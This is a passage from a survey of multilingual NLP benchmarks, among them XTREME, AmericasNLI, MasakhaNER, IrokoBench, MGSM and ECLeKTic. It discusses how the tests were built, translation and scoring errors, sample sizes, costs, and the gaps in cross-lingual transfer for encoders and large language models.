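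The retrieval gains came largely from making the training resemble the test. mBERT and XLM-R had been trained to predict hidden words, which did not require them to produce a useful vector for a whole sentence. VECO and similar models were also trained on pairs of translated sentences, which is close to the retrieval task. According to Ruder and colleagues, this parallel text did not significantly improve performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on English questions and answers also helps. In their experiments, XLM-R's Tatoeba score rose from 57.3% to 77.3% after such fine-tuning, although they used a slightly different set of languages. A model that gains 20 points this way had presumably already learned a good deal about the languages.

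XTREME's average weights its nine tasks equally, so the 31-point gain over XLM-R on the two retrieval tasks contributed only about 6.9 points of the 13.2-point rise. The other seven tasks must have gained about 8 points each on average, which is less than retrieval gained but more than "slight" progress.

### What XTREME-R changed

Ruder and colleagues dropped PAWS-X and BUCC, which left little room for improvement and covered few languages. They kept the other seven tasks and added three harder ones, for a total of ten.

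- **XCOPA** tests causal reasoning. The model reads a sentence and picks which of two others is causally linked to it, so guessing scores 50%. Models had reached 94.8% on the English original but only about 70% on the multilingual version.
- **LAReQA** has 13,090 questions, each with a correct answer in 11 languages, and the model must rank all 11 above every wrong answer in a pool of 13,014 sentences.
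- **Mewsli-X** has 15,000 mentions of people, places and other entities in news stories in 11 languages. For each one, the model must find the single correct description among a million, which are in 50 languages.

In LAReQA and Mewsli-X, the right answer may be in any language, so a model that favours text in the language of the question will miss answers in other languages. The language offset that Pires and colleagues found in mBERT's vectors can cause this bias, because it places texts in the same language closer together even when their meanings differ.

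The suite grew to 50 languages with the addition of Azerbaijani, Cusco Quechua, Gujarati, Haitian Creole, Lithuanian, Polish, Punjabi, Romanian, Ukrainian and Wolof. The number of language families rose from 12 to 14, but the ratio of families to languages fell slightly because half of the new languages are from well-represented branches of Indo-European.

Each baseline result below is an average over the task's languages. For LAReQA and Mewsli-X, the score is mean average precision over the first 20 results, which is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top. The third model, mT5-XXL, has 13 billion parameters, compared with 559 million for XLM-R.

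| Task | mBERT | XLM-R | mT5-XXL | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 66.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 92.8 |
| XCOPA | 56.1 | 69.2 | 74.9 | 97.6 |
| POS | 70.9 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| NER | 62.7 | 64.4 | 68.8 | – |
| XQuAD (F1) | 65.1 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 91.2 |
| MLQA (F1) | 61.3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 91.2 |
| Mewsli-X | 38.6 | 45.7 | – | – |
| LAReQA | 21.6 | 40.7 | – | – |
| Tatoeba | 43.3 | 77.3 | 45.7 | – |

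F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer. Model size helped with classification and question answering. On XNLI, mT5-XXL's gap was 8.3 points. But it scored below the much smaller XLM-R in tagging. The table omits mT5-XXL's Mewsli-X and LAReQA scores because Ruder and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune it for those tasks and used it without fine-tuning.

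Scores on the two new retrieval tasks depended heavily on whether the text and the correct match were in the same language. On Mewsli-X, where the match is a description, mBERT scored 85.7 and XLM-R 83.6 when the languages were the same, but 25.8 and 35.5 when they differed. On LAReQA, XLM-R scored about a point lower than mBERT when the languages were the same, but more than doubled its score when they differed, from 12.1 to 28.7. Average scores on the older tasks would not have shown that XLM-R's advantage was in retrieval across languages.

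### Template tests and metadata

Ruder and colleagues also wanted to show what kinds of question a model fails, without paying for a full dataset in every language, so they used sentence templates with slots for names, adjectives and objects. One English template produces "Ben is smaller than Frank" with the question "Who is less small?" Translating about 550 words into 49 languages cost $4,360 and produced 200 test cases per language for each of six skills.

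XLM-R, fine-tuned on English questions, failed 23.7% of the cases in English and 52.4% on average across languages. It failed 83.0% in Swahili and every case in Wolof. Comparisons like the one about Ben and Frank transferred poorly, with 7.0% failures in English and 47.3% on average. The model also failed most questions about degree, such as who is least happy about a project when one person is happy and another extremely happy. Its failure rate on these was 90.4% in English and 90.9% on average, so the transfer gap is close to zero because the model could rarely answer them even in English.

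High failure rates in other languages do not always mean that the model misunderstood. When XLM-R was asked in German for the job of a man described as a sales representative and Nigerian, it answered "Vertreter und nigerianisch", which gives his job but also his nationality, and the scoring counted this as a failure. Some translated templates were also unnatural, such as a Japanese question that meant roughly "Who is more not calm?" Ruder and colleagues recommend working closely with native speakers on future tests.

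XTREME-R connected the leaderboard to a tool that breaks scores down by features such as answer length. ERNIE-M, one of the top models, scored more than 40 points lower on Greek questions with the longest answers than on those with the shortest. New entries must also come with metadata, including the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining data, because a better score on the first leaderboard could reflect a better method or just more text. Teams had reported their data in gigabytes, tokens or sentence pairs, so even the amounts of text were hard to compare.

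### How much of the gap comes from training in English

Ruder and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the evaluation itself, since fine-tuning on English favours English. They note that models perform more similarly across languages when fine-tuned on each language's own data, and the 2020 results for TyDiQA-GoldP support this. After fine-tuning on English, mBERT's exact-match score was 63.6 in English and averaged 41.5 in the other eight languages. When Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned it separately on each language's own training data, the average for those eight was 62.6, which reduced the gap with English from 22 points to one.

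This comparison is imperfect because the languages had different amounts of training data. Still, it shows that neither harder test items nor a poor grasp of the languages can explain most of the 22 points.

"Artefact" is a misleading word for the remainder, because a zero-shot test is meant to measure what a model loses when it has labels only in English, and the TyDiQA-GoldP figures show that loss. The same 22 points don't measure how much worse mBERT is at Bengali or Finnish in general, since the loss is much smaller for anyone who can label data in the target language.

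### XGLUE and XTREME-UP

*XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) presented a rival suite at about the same time as XTREME. It has 11 tasks in 19 languages and, like XTREME, provides training data only in English. Six of the tasks were new and came from commercial search, advertising and news, such as judging whether an advertisement suits a search query. Two of these require the model to write a headline or a question, so the suite also tests whether it can produce text in a language for which it had no labelled examples. Liang and colleagues chose among versions of their own models by average score on labelled development data in all the languages, so their results are less strictly zero-shot than XTREME's.

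XGLUE was still in use in 2024, when *Can Machine Translation Bridge Multilingual Pretraining and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning?* (2024) compared the transfer of different models on eight of its tasks. Researchers have also worked with the individual tests outside the suites, for example by extending XNLI to Burmese in 2025.

Some of XTREME's creators have since moved away from the zero-shot design. In *XTREME-UP*, Ruder, Clark and colleagues (2023) call it scientifically compelling but less useful in practice, because people can usually label at least a little data. Their suite covers 88 under-represented languages and tests everyday tasks such as speech recognition, autocomplete and translation. For each task, the training data in each of these languages is limited to what a trained annotator could produce in eight hours, which for translation is 120 sentences at four minutes each. English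 and other high-resource languages may contribute unlimited training data but do not count towards the score. In their experiments, fine-tuning on hundreds of examples worked better than putting a few in a language model's prompt.

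## Test sets for low-resource and indigenous languages

Unlike most large suites, XTREME-UP covers languages with little text. XTREME was limited to languages with the 100 largest Wikipedias. As a result, although Africa has more than 2,000 languages, XTREME included only three from south of the Sahara (Swahili, Yoruba and Afrikaans). It included no indigenous language of the Americas.

The limit also affects what a transfer gap means, because models such as mBERT and XLM were pretrained on the languages it admits. Hu and colleagues count this overlap as an advantage, but it makes XTREME's averages a poor guide to transfer to languages that are rare in or missing from a model's pretraining data.

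### Ten indigenous languages of the Americas

*AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) tests natural language inference in Asháninka, Aymara, Bribri, Guaraní, Nahuatl, Otomí, Quechua, Rarámuri, Shipibo-Konibo and Wixarika. Most of these languages were absent from the pretraining text of the usual multilingual encoders. Quechua has 8 to 10 million speakers and Bribri about 7,000, while fewer than 100 people speak the variety of Otomí in the test.

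Speakers of the languages made the test by translating up to 750 items per language from XNLI. They worked from the Spanish part because translators from Spanish were easier to find than translators from English. The Spanish items are themselves translations, so a Quechua item is two translations away from the English original. Ebrahimi and colleagues used only items from face-to-face conversations, letters and telephone calls, which they judged easier to translate without borrowing many Spanish words. They also had to choose a dialect and a spelling for each language. Bribri, for example, has had a written form for only about 40 years, and writers still spell it in several ways.

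To check the labels, one annotator judged 450 items in three languages and recovered the original XNLI label for 81.8% in English, 71.6% in Spanish and 76.4% in Bribri. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that translation into Bribri did little damage. The Spanish result makes this hard to judge, because the Bribri text was translated from the Spanish and can hardly have preserved the labels better. Part of the difference between languages therefore probably reflects the annotator. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't check the other nine languages.

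They then compared several ways of applying the smaller "base" version of XLM-R to the ten languages. One was translate-test, which here means translating the test items into Spanish.

| Method | Labelled training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 33.3% |
| Zero-shot | English | 38.5% |
| Zero-shot | Spanish | 38.0% |
| Zero-shot after continued pretraining | English | 43.7% |
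| Zero-shot after continued pretraining | Spanish | 43.9% |
| Translate-test | Spanish | 40.2% |
| Translate-train | Spanish, machine-translated into each language | 49.1% |

The two zero-shot models averaged 74.2% and 75.4% on XNLI's own 15 languages. Most of what they had learned about inference therefore did not transfer to languages absent from their training data.

Continued pretraining means pretraining XLM-R further on unlabelled target-language text before fine-tuning it. It helped most where there was the most text. Ebrahimi and colleagues had 125,008 sentences of Quechua, and accuracy in that language rose from 37.2% to 61.8% when the model was fine-tuned on English labels. Quechua alone accounts for almost half of the average gain. In Otomí, for which they had 4,889 sentences, accuracy fell slightly.

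### Why poor translations helped

Translate-train gave the best average even though the translation systems were very bad. The best system translating out of Spanish scored 3.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test why training on such text worked, but their results suggest two reasons.

One difference between translate-test and translate-train is where the translation errors fall. In translate-test, a bad translation can destroy the content of the item the model has to label, and Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that this happened often. In translate-train, the test item stays as a speaker wrote it, and the errors are spread over about 390,000 training examples. If the system translates a word wrongly but consistently, the model can still learn which label the word tends to accompany. Zero-shot transfer provides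 no translated examples, so the model must rely on what it learned about a language such as Aymara during pretraining.

The other reason is that English inference data contains clues in the hypothesis alone, because crowd workers tend to write each kind of hypothesis in recognisable ways. When Ebrahimi and colleagues removed the premises, translate-train still scored 44.2%, while the zero-shot model trained on Spanish scored 34.7%, close to guessing. Translate-train led by 9.6 points without the premises and 11.1 points with them, so most of its gain could come from learning the target-language form of these clues instead of from better inference.

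### Names in African news

*MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) tests named entity recognition on news, which is written for readers rather than for research. It labels people, places, organisations and dates in ten African languages. The annotators, all native speakers and co-authors of the paper, volunteered through Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages. The text came from outlets such as the Rwandan site IGIHE and the Luganda newspaper *Bukedde*, though for half of the languages it came from the foreign broadcasters BBC, Voice of America and Deutsche Welle.

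Adelani and colleagues calculated agreement between annotators after the annotators had discussed their disagreements in workshops. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.959 to 1.000 for whole names. In the four languages with a perfect score, each pair of annotators had instructions to resolve conflicts between themselves. The scores therefore show that speakers could settle on an answer, but not that they would have reached it independently.

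The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R on one language and tested it on others. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of names the model found with the share of names it marked that were correct, and averaged the scores over six languages: Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Wolof and Yoruba.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English news, over 14,000 sentences | 37.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin news, 2,100 sentences | 36.8 |
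| Swahili news, 2,104 sentences | 52.3 |
| Hausa news, 1,903 sentences | 53.1 |
| The target language's own news | 77.3 |

Training on Hausa beat training on English by 16 points with less than a seventh as many sentences. The gap can't be credited to the language alone, because the Hausa training set came from the same project as the test sets and covered some of the same people and places. English did worst on organisations, with an F1 of 27.0 against 57.5 for Hausa.

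Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 20 languages in *MasakhaNER 2.0* and paid the annotators. They collected news originally written in nine of the languages. They could not find enough in the other eleven, so they used human translations of English and French news. Agreement ranged from 0.907 to 1.000, but this was again measured after coordinators had intervened. For Nigerian Pidgin, kappa was 0.648 before the annotators discussed their differences and 0.966 afterwards.

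To compare source languages, Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned a newer encoder, mDeBERTaV3, on each of 42 languages. The average F1 on the 20 African languages was 56.9 with transfer from English, 71.3 with transfer from the best source for each language, and 87.3 with training on the target language itself.

The 14-point gain from choosing a better source language is an upper bound, since finding the best source required labelled data in the target language. When a ranking model predicted the best source instead, its first choices gave an average score of 64.2, achieving about half of the gain. The model's most useful features were geographic distance and the number of shared names. This fits the idea that shared content matters as well as shared grammar, since the same politicians and cities appear in the news of neighbouring languages.

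The gain over English also varied widely between languages. For isiXhosa, F1 was 24.5 with English as the source and 83.7 with isiZulu. For Swahili, it was 87.9 with English and 88.7 with German, the best source. Three languages, chiShona, isiXhosa and isiZulu, account for nearly half of the total gain. In these languages, writers put the capital letter of a name after a prefix, as in "isiZulu", and a model that has learned English capitalisation may miss such names.

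### Questions written without sight of the answer

MasakhaNER's annotators labelled existing text. For question answering, someone has to write the questions, and their difficulty depends partly on how much the writer knows when writing them.

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) built *TyDi QA* from questions written in 11 languages, without translation. Each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the snippet did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet. In the paper's example, a snippet about apples leads someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. A web search then found a Wikipedia article in the same language, and annotators marked the passage and the shortest span that answered the question, or recorded that the article had no answer.

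The question writers for TyDi QA had not seen the answers, so they couldn't copy the wording. In Arabic, questions in the simplified version of TyDi QA share an average of 0.26 words with the text around the answer, compared with 0.61 in MLQA and 1.29 in XQuAD, whose questions are translations. XQuAD's original English questions share 1.52 words and TyDi QA's English questions share 0.38, so translation is not the main cause of the difference. The English writers for XQuAD had seen the answers, and the translators preserved much of the resulting overlap.

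People also ask about different things in different languages. One Bengali writer asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English questions would rarely mention. Translated questions keep the English writers' interests and the assumptions they thought too obvious to state.

The drawback is that the languages no longer have the same test. Only 24% of the Swahili articles contained a passage that answered the question, compared with 76% of the Arabic articles, and the Swahili articles were on average about a third as long.

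### Large language models on African languages

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) returned to translation in *IrokoBench* so that they could compare the same items across languages. Professional translators put parts of three English tests into 16 African languages: XNLI for inference, MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge and MGSM for school mathematics. Swahili versions of XNLI and MGSM already existed. Most translators worked from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French.

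GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, had the highest average of the language models tested. Its scores, using the best of five prompts for each test, were as follows:

| Test | Test items per language | English | French | Swahili | Wolof | Average of 16 African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | 600 | 89.2% | 82.3% | 71.5% | 52.7% | 64.3% |
| AfriMMLU | 500 | 87.4% | 83.2% | 77.4% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
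| AfriMGSM | 250 | 84.0% | 68.8% | 78.8% | 28.0% | 52.6% |

These gaps of 25 to 31 points date from 2024 and don't measure current models, because several generations have since replaced GPT-4o. The differences among African languages are more likely to last, because they follow the amount of text on the web in each language. Adelani and colleagues identify Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof as the weakest, and each has under 50 million characters of available text.

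A much smaller model, AfroXLMR-76L, did slightly better on inference. This encoder has 559 million parameters and was pretrained on all the languages in AfriXNLI. After fine-tuning on English inference data alone, it averaged 65.7%. Pretraining on the target languages therefore mattered more than model size for this task.

The Lingala results in AfriXNLI suggest a fault in the test. GPT-4o scored 32.7%, and the four other models with published scores for each language were also within about a point of chance. Scores stayed near chance when the items were machine-translated into English. Yet GPT-4o can read Lingala, since it scored 61.0% in the language on AfriMMLU and 51.2% on AfriMGSM. A likely explanation is that the labels and sentence pairs became misaligned. Without Lingala, GPT-4o's AfriXNLI average rises to 66.4%, and its gap with English shrinks by two points. Test builders can easily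 catch this kind of error by looking for a language in which every model scores at chance on one test but not on others.

*AfroBench* (2023) combines 22 datasets covering 64 African languages, only about 3% of the continent's total. Its 15 tasks range from text classification and named entity recognition to mathematics.

### Translated or original items

Translated test items, such as those in AmericasNLI and IrokoBench, are better for measuring how much a model's performance drops when the language changes, provided the translations are accurate.

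Original items are better than translated ones for estimating how well a model will serve a language's speakers. More than half of the names in MasakhaNER 2.0 that researchers could trace to a country are African. AfriMMLU contains translations of questions that students in the United States gathered. Adelani and colleagues kept only five subjects that seemed culturally neutral and easy to translate, partly because African schools teach many technical subjects only in English or French. A Wolof speaker may never discuss microeconomics in Wolof, so a low score on that subject may matter little.

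When test questions are written separately in each language instead of translated, differences in content can be mistaken for differences in how well a model handles each language. In TyDi QA, after training on all the languages together, mBERT had an F1 of 81.3 for finding the right passage in Telugu and 62.5 in English. Human annotators also scored higher in Telugu, with 95.0 against 69.4 in English, so mBERT's higher score does not mean that it read Telugu better. It was about 14 points behind the annotators in Telugu and about 7 behind in English. Comparing a model with people on the same questions removes some of the difference in difficulty, although these human scores are rough because they come from comparing one annotator with two others.

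Another option is to write items in the target language and translate them into English, as Artetxe and colleagues did for Spanish. This gives real local content and matched items, but the measured gap will tend to be too small.

### Small samples, cost and the supply of speakers

For a test with $n$ independent items and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

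In Aymara, XLM-R fine-tuned on English scored 36.1% on AmericasNLI's 750 items, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.361 \times 0.639}{750}} \approx 0.0175.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 32.7% to 39.6%. This includes 33.3%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the model may be no better than chance. Ebrahimi and colleagues averaged three training runs, but that does not remove this sampling error because every run used the same test items.

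Averaging over the ten languages reduces sampling error less than averaging over unrelated items would, because the items are translations of one another. An item that is confusing in Aymara may well be confusing in Quechua too. The standard error of the 38.5% average would be 0.6 points if the roughly 7,500 items were unrelated and 1.8 points if each item behaved identically in every language, and the average is above chance in either case.

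Matched items help in comparing two models or two languages, because the researcher can count the items answered correctly by only one model or in only one language. They help more when the two sets of results agree more often. Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated that a 750-item test could have as little as a 31% chance of detecting the difference between 43.9% and 49.1% accuracy, or nearly a 100% chance if the models mostly succeed on the same items.

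A test set needs about 2,400 items to narrow the 95% confidence interval to two points either way at 50% accuracy. For AfriXNLI, Adelani and colleagues paid $549.78 to translate 1,020 items in South Africa and $355.86 in Nigeria. At those rates, 2,400 items would cost roughly $1,300 or $840 per language, before any independent check of the labels. Labelling names costs less. Annotators for MasakhaNER 2.0 earned $10 an hour and labelled about 200 sentences an hour, so three people could each label the same 1,000 test sentences for a total of $150, plus training and review.

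Finding translators and annotators is often harder than paying them. IrokoBench leaves out whole language families, partly for lack of contact with professional translators. The first MasakhaNER had only two annotators for Luo, which has 4 million speakers, and its Luo test set has 185 sentences. Translators for the variety of Otomí in AmericasNLI completed 748 test items but only 222 development items. That variety has fewer than 100 speakers, so a larger budget might not have produced many more items.

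## Test suites for large language models

Researchers test most large language models by writing the question into a prompt and scoring the reply, without first fine-tuning the model on English examples. IrokoBench, for example, tested GPT-4o this way in Wolof. The results are harder to interpret than an encoder's because these models have no single, known source language. Researchers must also choose the language of the prompt, the language in which the model reasons, and how to extract and grade the answer, and any of these choices can create or hide a gap between languages.

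The four suites below test different abilities.

| Suite | What the model must do | Test items per language | Languages | Source of the other versions | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (2022) | Solve a school maths problem | 250 | 11 | Professional translators | A number |
| Belebele (2023) | Answer a question about a passage | 900 | 122 varieties | Human translators | One of four options |
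| MMLU-ProX (2025) | Answer an exam question | 11,759, or 588 in the "lite" version | 29 | Machine translation, with expert checks in 15 languages | One of ten options |
| ECLeKTic (2025) | Recall a fact | 384 | 12 | Machine translation with human correction | A few words |

### MGSM and the language of the prompt

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) introduced MGSM, which uses 250 problems from GSM8K, an English collection of grade-school mathematics. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. Translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, then translated the problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

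The main model in the 2022 tests was PaLM-540B, a Google model whose training text was 78% English and less than 0.01% Swahili. Shi and colleagues gave it solved examples before each problem and varied the language of the examples and of the reasoning steps. The averages and gaps here are calculated from their scores for each language.

| Prompt | English | Average of the other ten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
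| Examples in the question's language, no reasoning steps | 22.0% | 18.3% | 3.7 |
| Examples and reasoning in the question's language | 62.4% | 46.7% | 15.7 |
| Example questions in the question's language, reasoning in English | 62.4% | 50.1% | 12.3 |
| Examples and reasoning in English | 62.4% | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| Google Translate puts the question into English first | 62.4% | 54.2% | 8.2 |

The fourth prompt gives the largest gap. It is the closest to zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, since all its solved examples are in English. Translating the example questions into the test question's language cuts the gap from 30.4 points to 12.3 with the same model and problems. The smallest gap comes from the worst method, which solves few problems in any language. A transfer gap for a prompted model therefore means little unless the prompt is also given.

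Many current models reason before they answer, and their reasoning can be in a different language from the problem. Bajpai and colleagues found that 99% of Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on MGSM was in English, even when the problem was in another language. A high score in Telugu therefore shows that the model can read a Telugu problem and report a number, but not that it can reason in Telugu.

### How much of MGSM's gap was real

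*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on MGSM with a prompt and scoring code from the data-science site Kaggle. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Models are trained on much more French than Swahili, so the low French score suggested a fault in the test.

The professional translators made some mistakes. In one English problem, "every second glass" is cheaper, but in the German version each additional glass is cheaper. Another German version asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English asks how many are not. In a third, an orange costs "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of "5 less". A model that correctly answers such a question as translated is marked wrong.

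The English questions had faults too, and Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250. In one, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries rise by 40%. Their combined salary is then about $99,077, but the official answer is $95,200, which would be right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. Most of the other changes removed ambiguities, such as whether to give a time in minutes or seconds.

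The scoring code lowered scores further. It finds the word for "answer" in the reply, deletes any commas after it, and takes the last number, reading a full stop as a decimal point. If a model writes two thousand in French as "2.000", the code reads 2. It also fails to convert Bengali numerals, which Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, often used. Peter and colleagues wrote a more tolerant rule that takes the last number in the reply and removes the separators, which is safe because every correct answer is a whole number. When they also converted Bengali numerals, Gemma's Bengali score on the original questions rose from 45.2% to 86.4%.

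To find bad translations, the researchers looked for questions that most strong models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these again, a Gemini model checked that the new translations preserved the facts, and the researchers tested whether models could now solve them. If models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the original question if it was ambiguous. The table gives the gaps between English and the average of the other ten languages, calculated from the researchers' scores.

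| Model | Original test | New answer extraction only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.6 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 5.1 |

GPT-5's French gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is three questions out of 250. The new extraction rule alone raised its French score from 80.0% to 90.0%, the corrected questions alone raised it to 88.0%, and the two together raised it to 98.4%. French was unusual, because on the original questions the new rule did not change GPT-5's score in German, Japanese, Russian, Swahili, Thai or Chinese. Averaged over all ten languages, the corrected questions narrowed its gap more than the new rule did.

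Peter and colleagues reworked questions that the strongest models had failed until models could solve them, which makes near-zero gaps likely for the strongest models. The method can also miss translation errors that don't prevent a model from solving the question. One German translation says "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended meaning, and the researchers noticed the error only by reading the translation. Still, the translation errors they quote are plainly errors, and the gains from better extraction don't depend on how they chose the questions.

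Some gaps between languages remained on the corrected test. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English but 81.2% in Swahili. Peter and colleagues also warn that harder tests might still reveal gaps, because MGSM is now very easy for the best models.

### Belebele: fine-tuned and prompted models on the same questions

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tests reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. These cover 115 languages, since Hindi, for example, counts once in its usual script and once in Latin letters. Annotators wrote 900 English questions about 488 short passages from an existing translation test set. The question translators could see the translated passage, so they could keep their wording consistent with it. XNLI's translators could not do this for a premise and its hypothesis.

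Bandarkar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because tasks that require the exact words from a passage are more sensitive to differences in word forms between languages. They also removed questions that a model could answer using shortcuts. A classifier that used only word counts scored 28%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The same test covered both fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English questions, scored 76.2% in English and averaged 53.8% in the other language varieties. Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, scored 90.9% in English with five English examples in the prompt, but averaged 47.7% in the other varieties. Its gap was 43.2 points, nearly twice XLM-R's 22.4. XLM-R's pretraining text had a more even mix of languages, which probably matters more here than the difference between fine-tuning and prompting. These models are long out of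 date, so the scores are of historical interest, but the questions can still test current models in languages that few other suites cover.

### MMLU-ProX and answers in the wrong format

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a translation of an English exam that covers subjects from law to engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated each question, criticised its own version and revised it, and a model from another company flagged serious discrepancies. Two professional translators then rated 280 questions in each of 15 languages, but the other languages had no expert check. Average accuracy was 4.70 out of 5 for Chinese, 4.14 for Wolof and 4.06 for Yoruba. Translation errors are therefore probably more common in the languages where models score lowest.

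Using the same translation procedure for every language avoids a problem with Global-MMLU, which mixes professional, volunteer and machine translation across its 42 languages. In the 2025 results, the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.5% in English, 75.0% in Swahili and 58.6% in Wolof.

Some scores are hard to explain by language ability. InternLM3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 28.9% in Serbian and 0.0% in Czech. Guessing among the ten options would give about 10%, so the scoring code almost certainly failed to find an answer in the Czech replies. GPT-4o scored 69.6% in German but 59.9% in English, a gap that probably also reflects the format of its replies.

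Instructions can also change the result. Xuan and colleagues gave models five examples with written reasoning. In 2026, Bajpai and colleagues used the lite version, gave no examples, and told the model to reply only with the letter of its choice. Gemma 3 27B, which both studies tested, scored 66.5% in English with a gap of 10.2 points in the first study, and about 45.8% with a gap of 6.4 points in the second. The choice of questions cannot account for much of this, since scores on the lite and full versions differed by only 1.1 points on average.

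Reasoning before answering can also close the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.9 points lower in other languages than in English with its reasoning mode off, but 1.9 points higher with it on.

### ECLeKTic: facts with a known source language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts that a model had probably learned in one language only. From each of 12 Wikipedias, they sampled 100 articles that had no equivalent in the other 11 and had at least 100 views in 2023. Gemini wrote a question from the opening of each article. Annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added missing context, so that a Hebrew question about "Survivor", for example, specified the Israeli version of the programme. This left 384 questions, which machine translation and human correction put into all 12 languages. One asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. (The answer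 is Tobias Meister.)

Of the four suites, this one comes closest to training in one language and testing in another, because each question has an identifiable source language. A correct answer in that language is evidence that the model learned the fact. The researcher can then ask the same question in a language in which the model probably had little chance to learn it.

Unlike in the original design, the researcher doesn't control the training data and has to assume that Wikipedia reflects it. The test also measures the transfer of facts, whereas XNLI measures the transfer of a skill. Goldman and colleagues checked whether their results depended on obscure articles by making a second version with 964 questions from popular articles, and the models ranked in the same order.

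They report two scores. The transfer score counts only facts that the model knew in the source language, and is the share it could also give in the language of the test. Overall success counts a question only if the model answers correctly in both languages, so

$$\text{overall success} = \text{share known in the source language} \times \text{transfer score}.$$

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, so it recalled 64% of the facts in their source language. GPT-4o recalled fewer, about 58%, but had a slightly higher transfer score, 67.0%.

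Grading is harder here than on MGSM because an answer can take many forms. Goldman and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and gave it the relevant article text. Bajpai and colleagues worried that a judge might favour models from its own family, so they took a majority vote of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared the votes with exact matching on questions whose answer is a year. They report agreement above 99.9% overall but only 72% to 83% in East Asian languages, and these figures are difficult to reconcile. They attribute the lower agreement to number formats that the exact-matching code could not read.

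### Why knowledge and reasoning may transfer differently

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, separated reasoning from knowledge retrieval by constructing reasoning tasks that require no stored facts. This reasoning transferred almost perfectly between languages, but transfer was much weaker when tasks also required retrieving knowledge. The neurons activated in different languages also overlapped more for reasoning tasks than for knowledge tasks. The researchers hypothesize that models use the same mechanisms to reason in different languages but store facts separately for each language.

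An experiment with hints on ECLeKTic fits this account. Without hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overall success of 34.5%. Telling it to use its knowledge in other languages raised this only to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and giving the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%, so the model had stored some facts that it could not retrieve from the question alone. With the article text in the prompt, still in the source language, it reached 94.3%. Part of that last gain is unrelated to transfer, because the model knew only about 55% of the facts even in their source language. But the result shows that the model could read a text in one language and answer in another.

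The newest results for the three suites come from Bajpai and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested 20 models in 2026. For each suite, the table gives the average score outside the source language, with the gap in brackets. Developers have since released newer models.

| Model | ECLeKTic | MMLU-ProX-Lite | Corrected MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% (8.0) | 82.1% (−1.4) | 99.3% (0.4) |
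| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% (10.3) | 76.7% (5.8) | 90.4% (−1.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% (8.7) | 59.5% (7.4) | 98.7% (−2.6) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6% (5.5) | 59.4% (4.8) | 98.3% (1.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% (2.4) | 72.3% (6.6) | 97.0% (2.6) |

For the first three models, the gap is largest on ECLeKTic, the only one of the three suites designed around stored facts. Bajpai and colleagues consider the other two nearly solved as tests of transfer. GPT-OSS-120B's small gap on ECLeKTic does not indicate good transfer, because it gave only about 28% of the facts correctly in their source language, so its score had little room to fall in other languages. Each MMLU-ProX-Lite figure is an average over 28 languages, so a poor result in Wolof has little effect on it.

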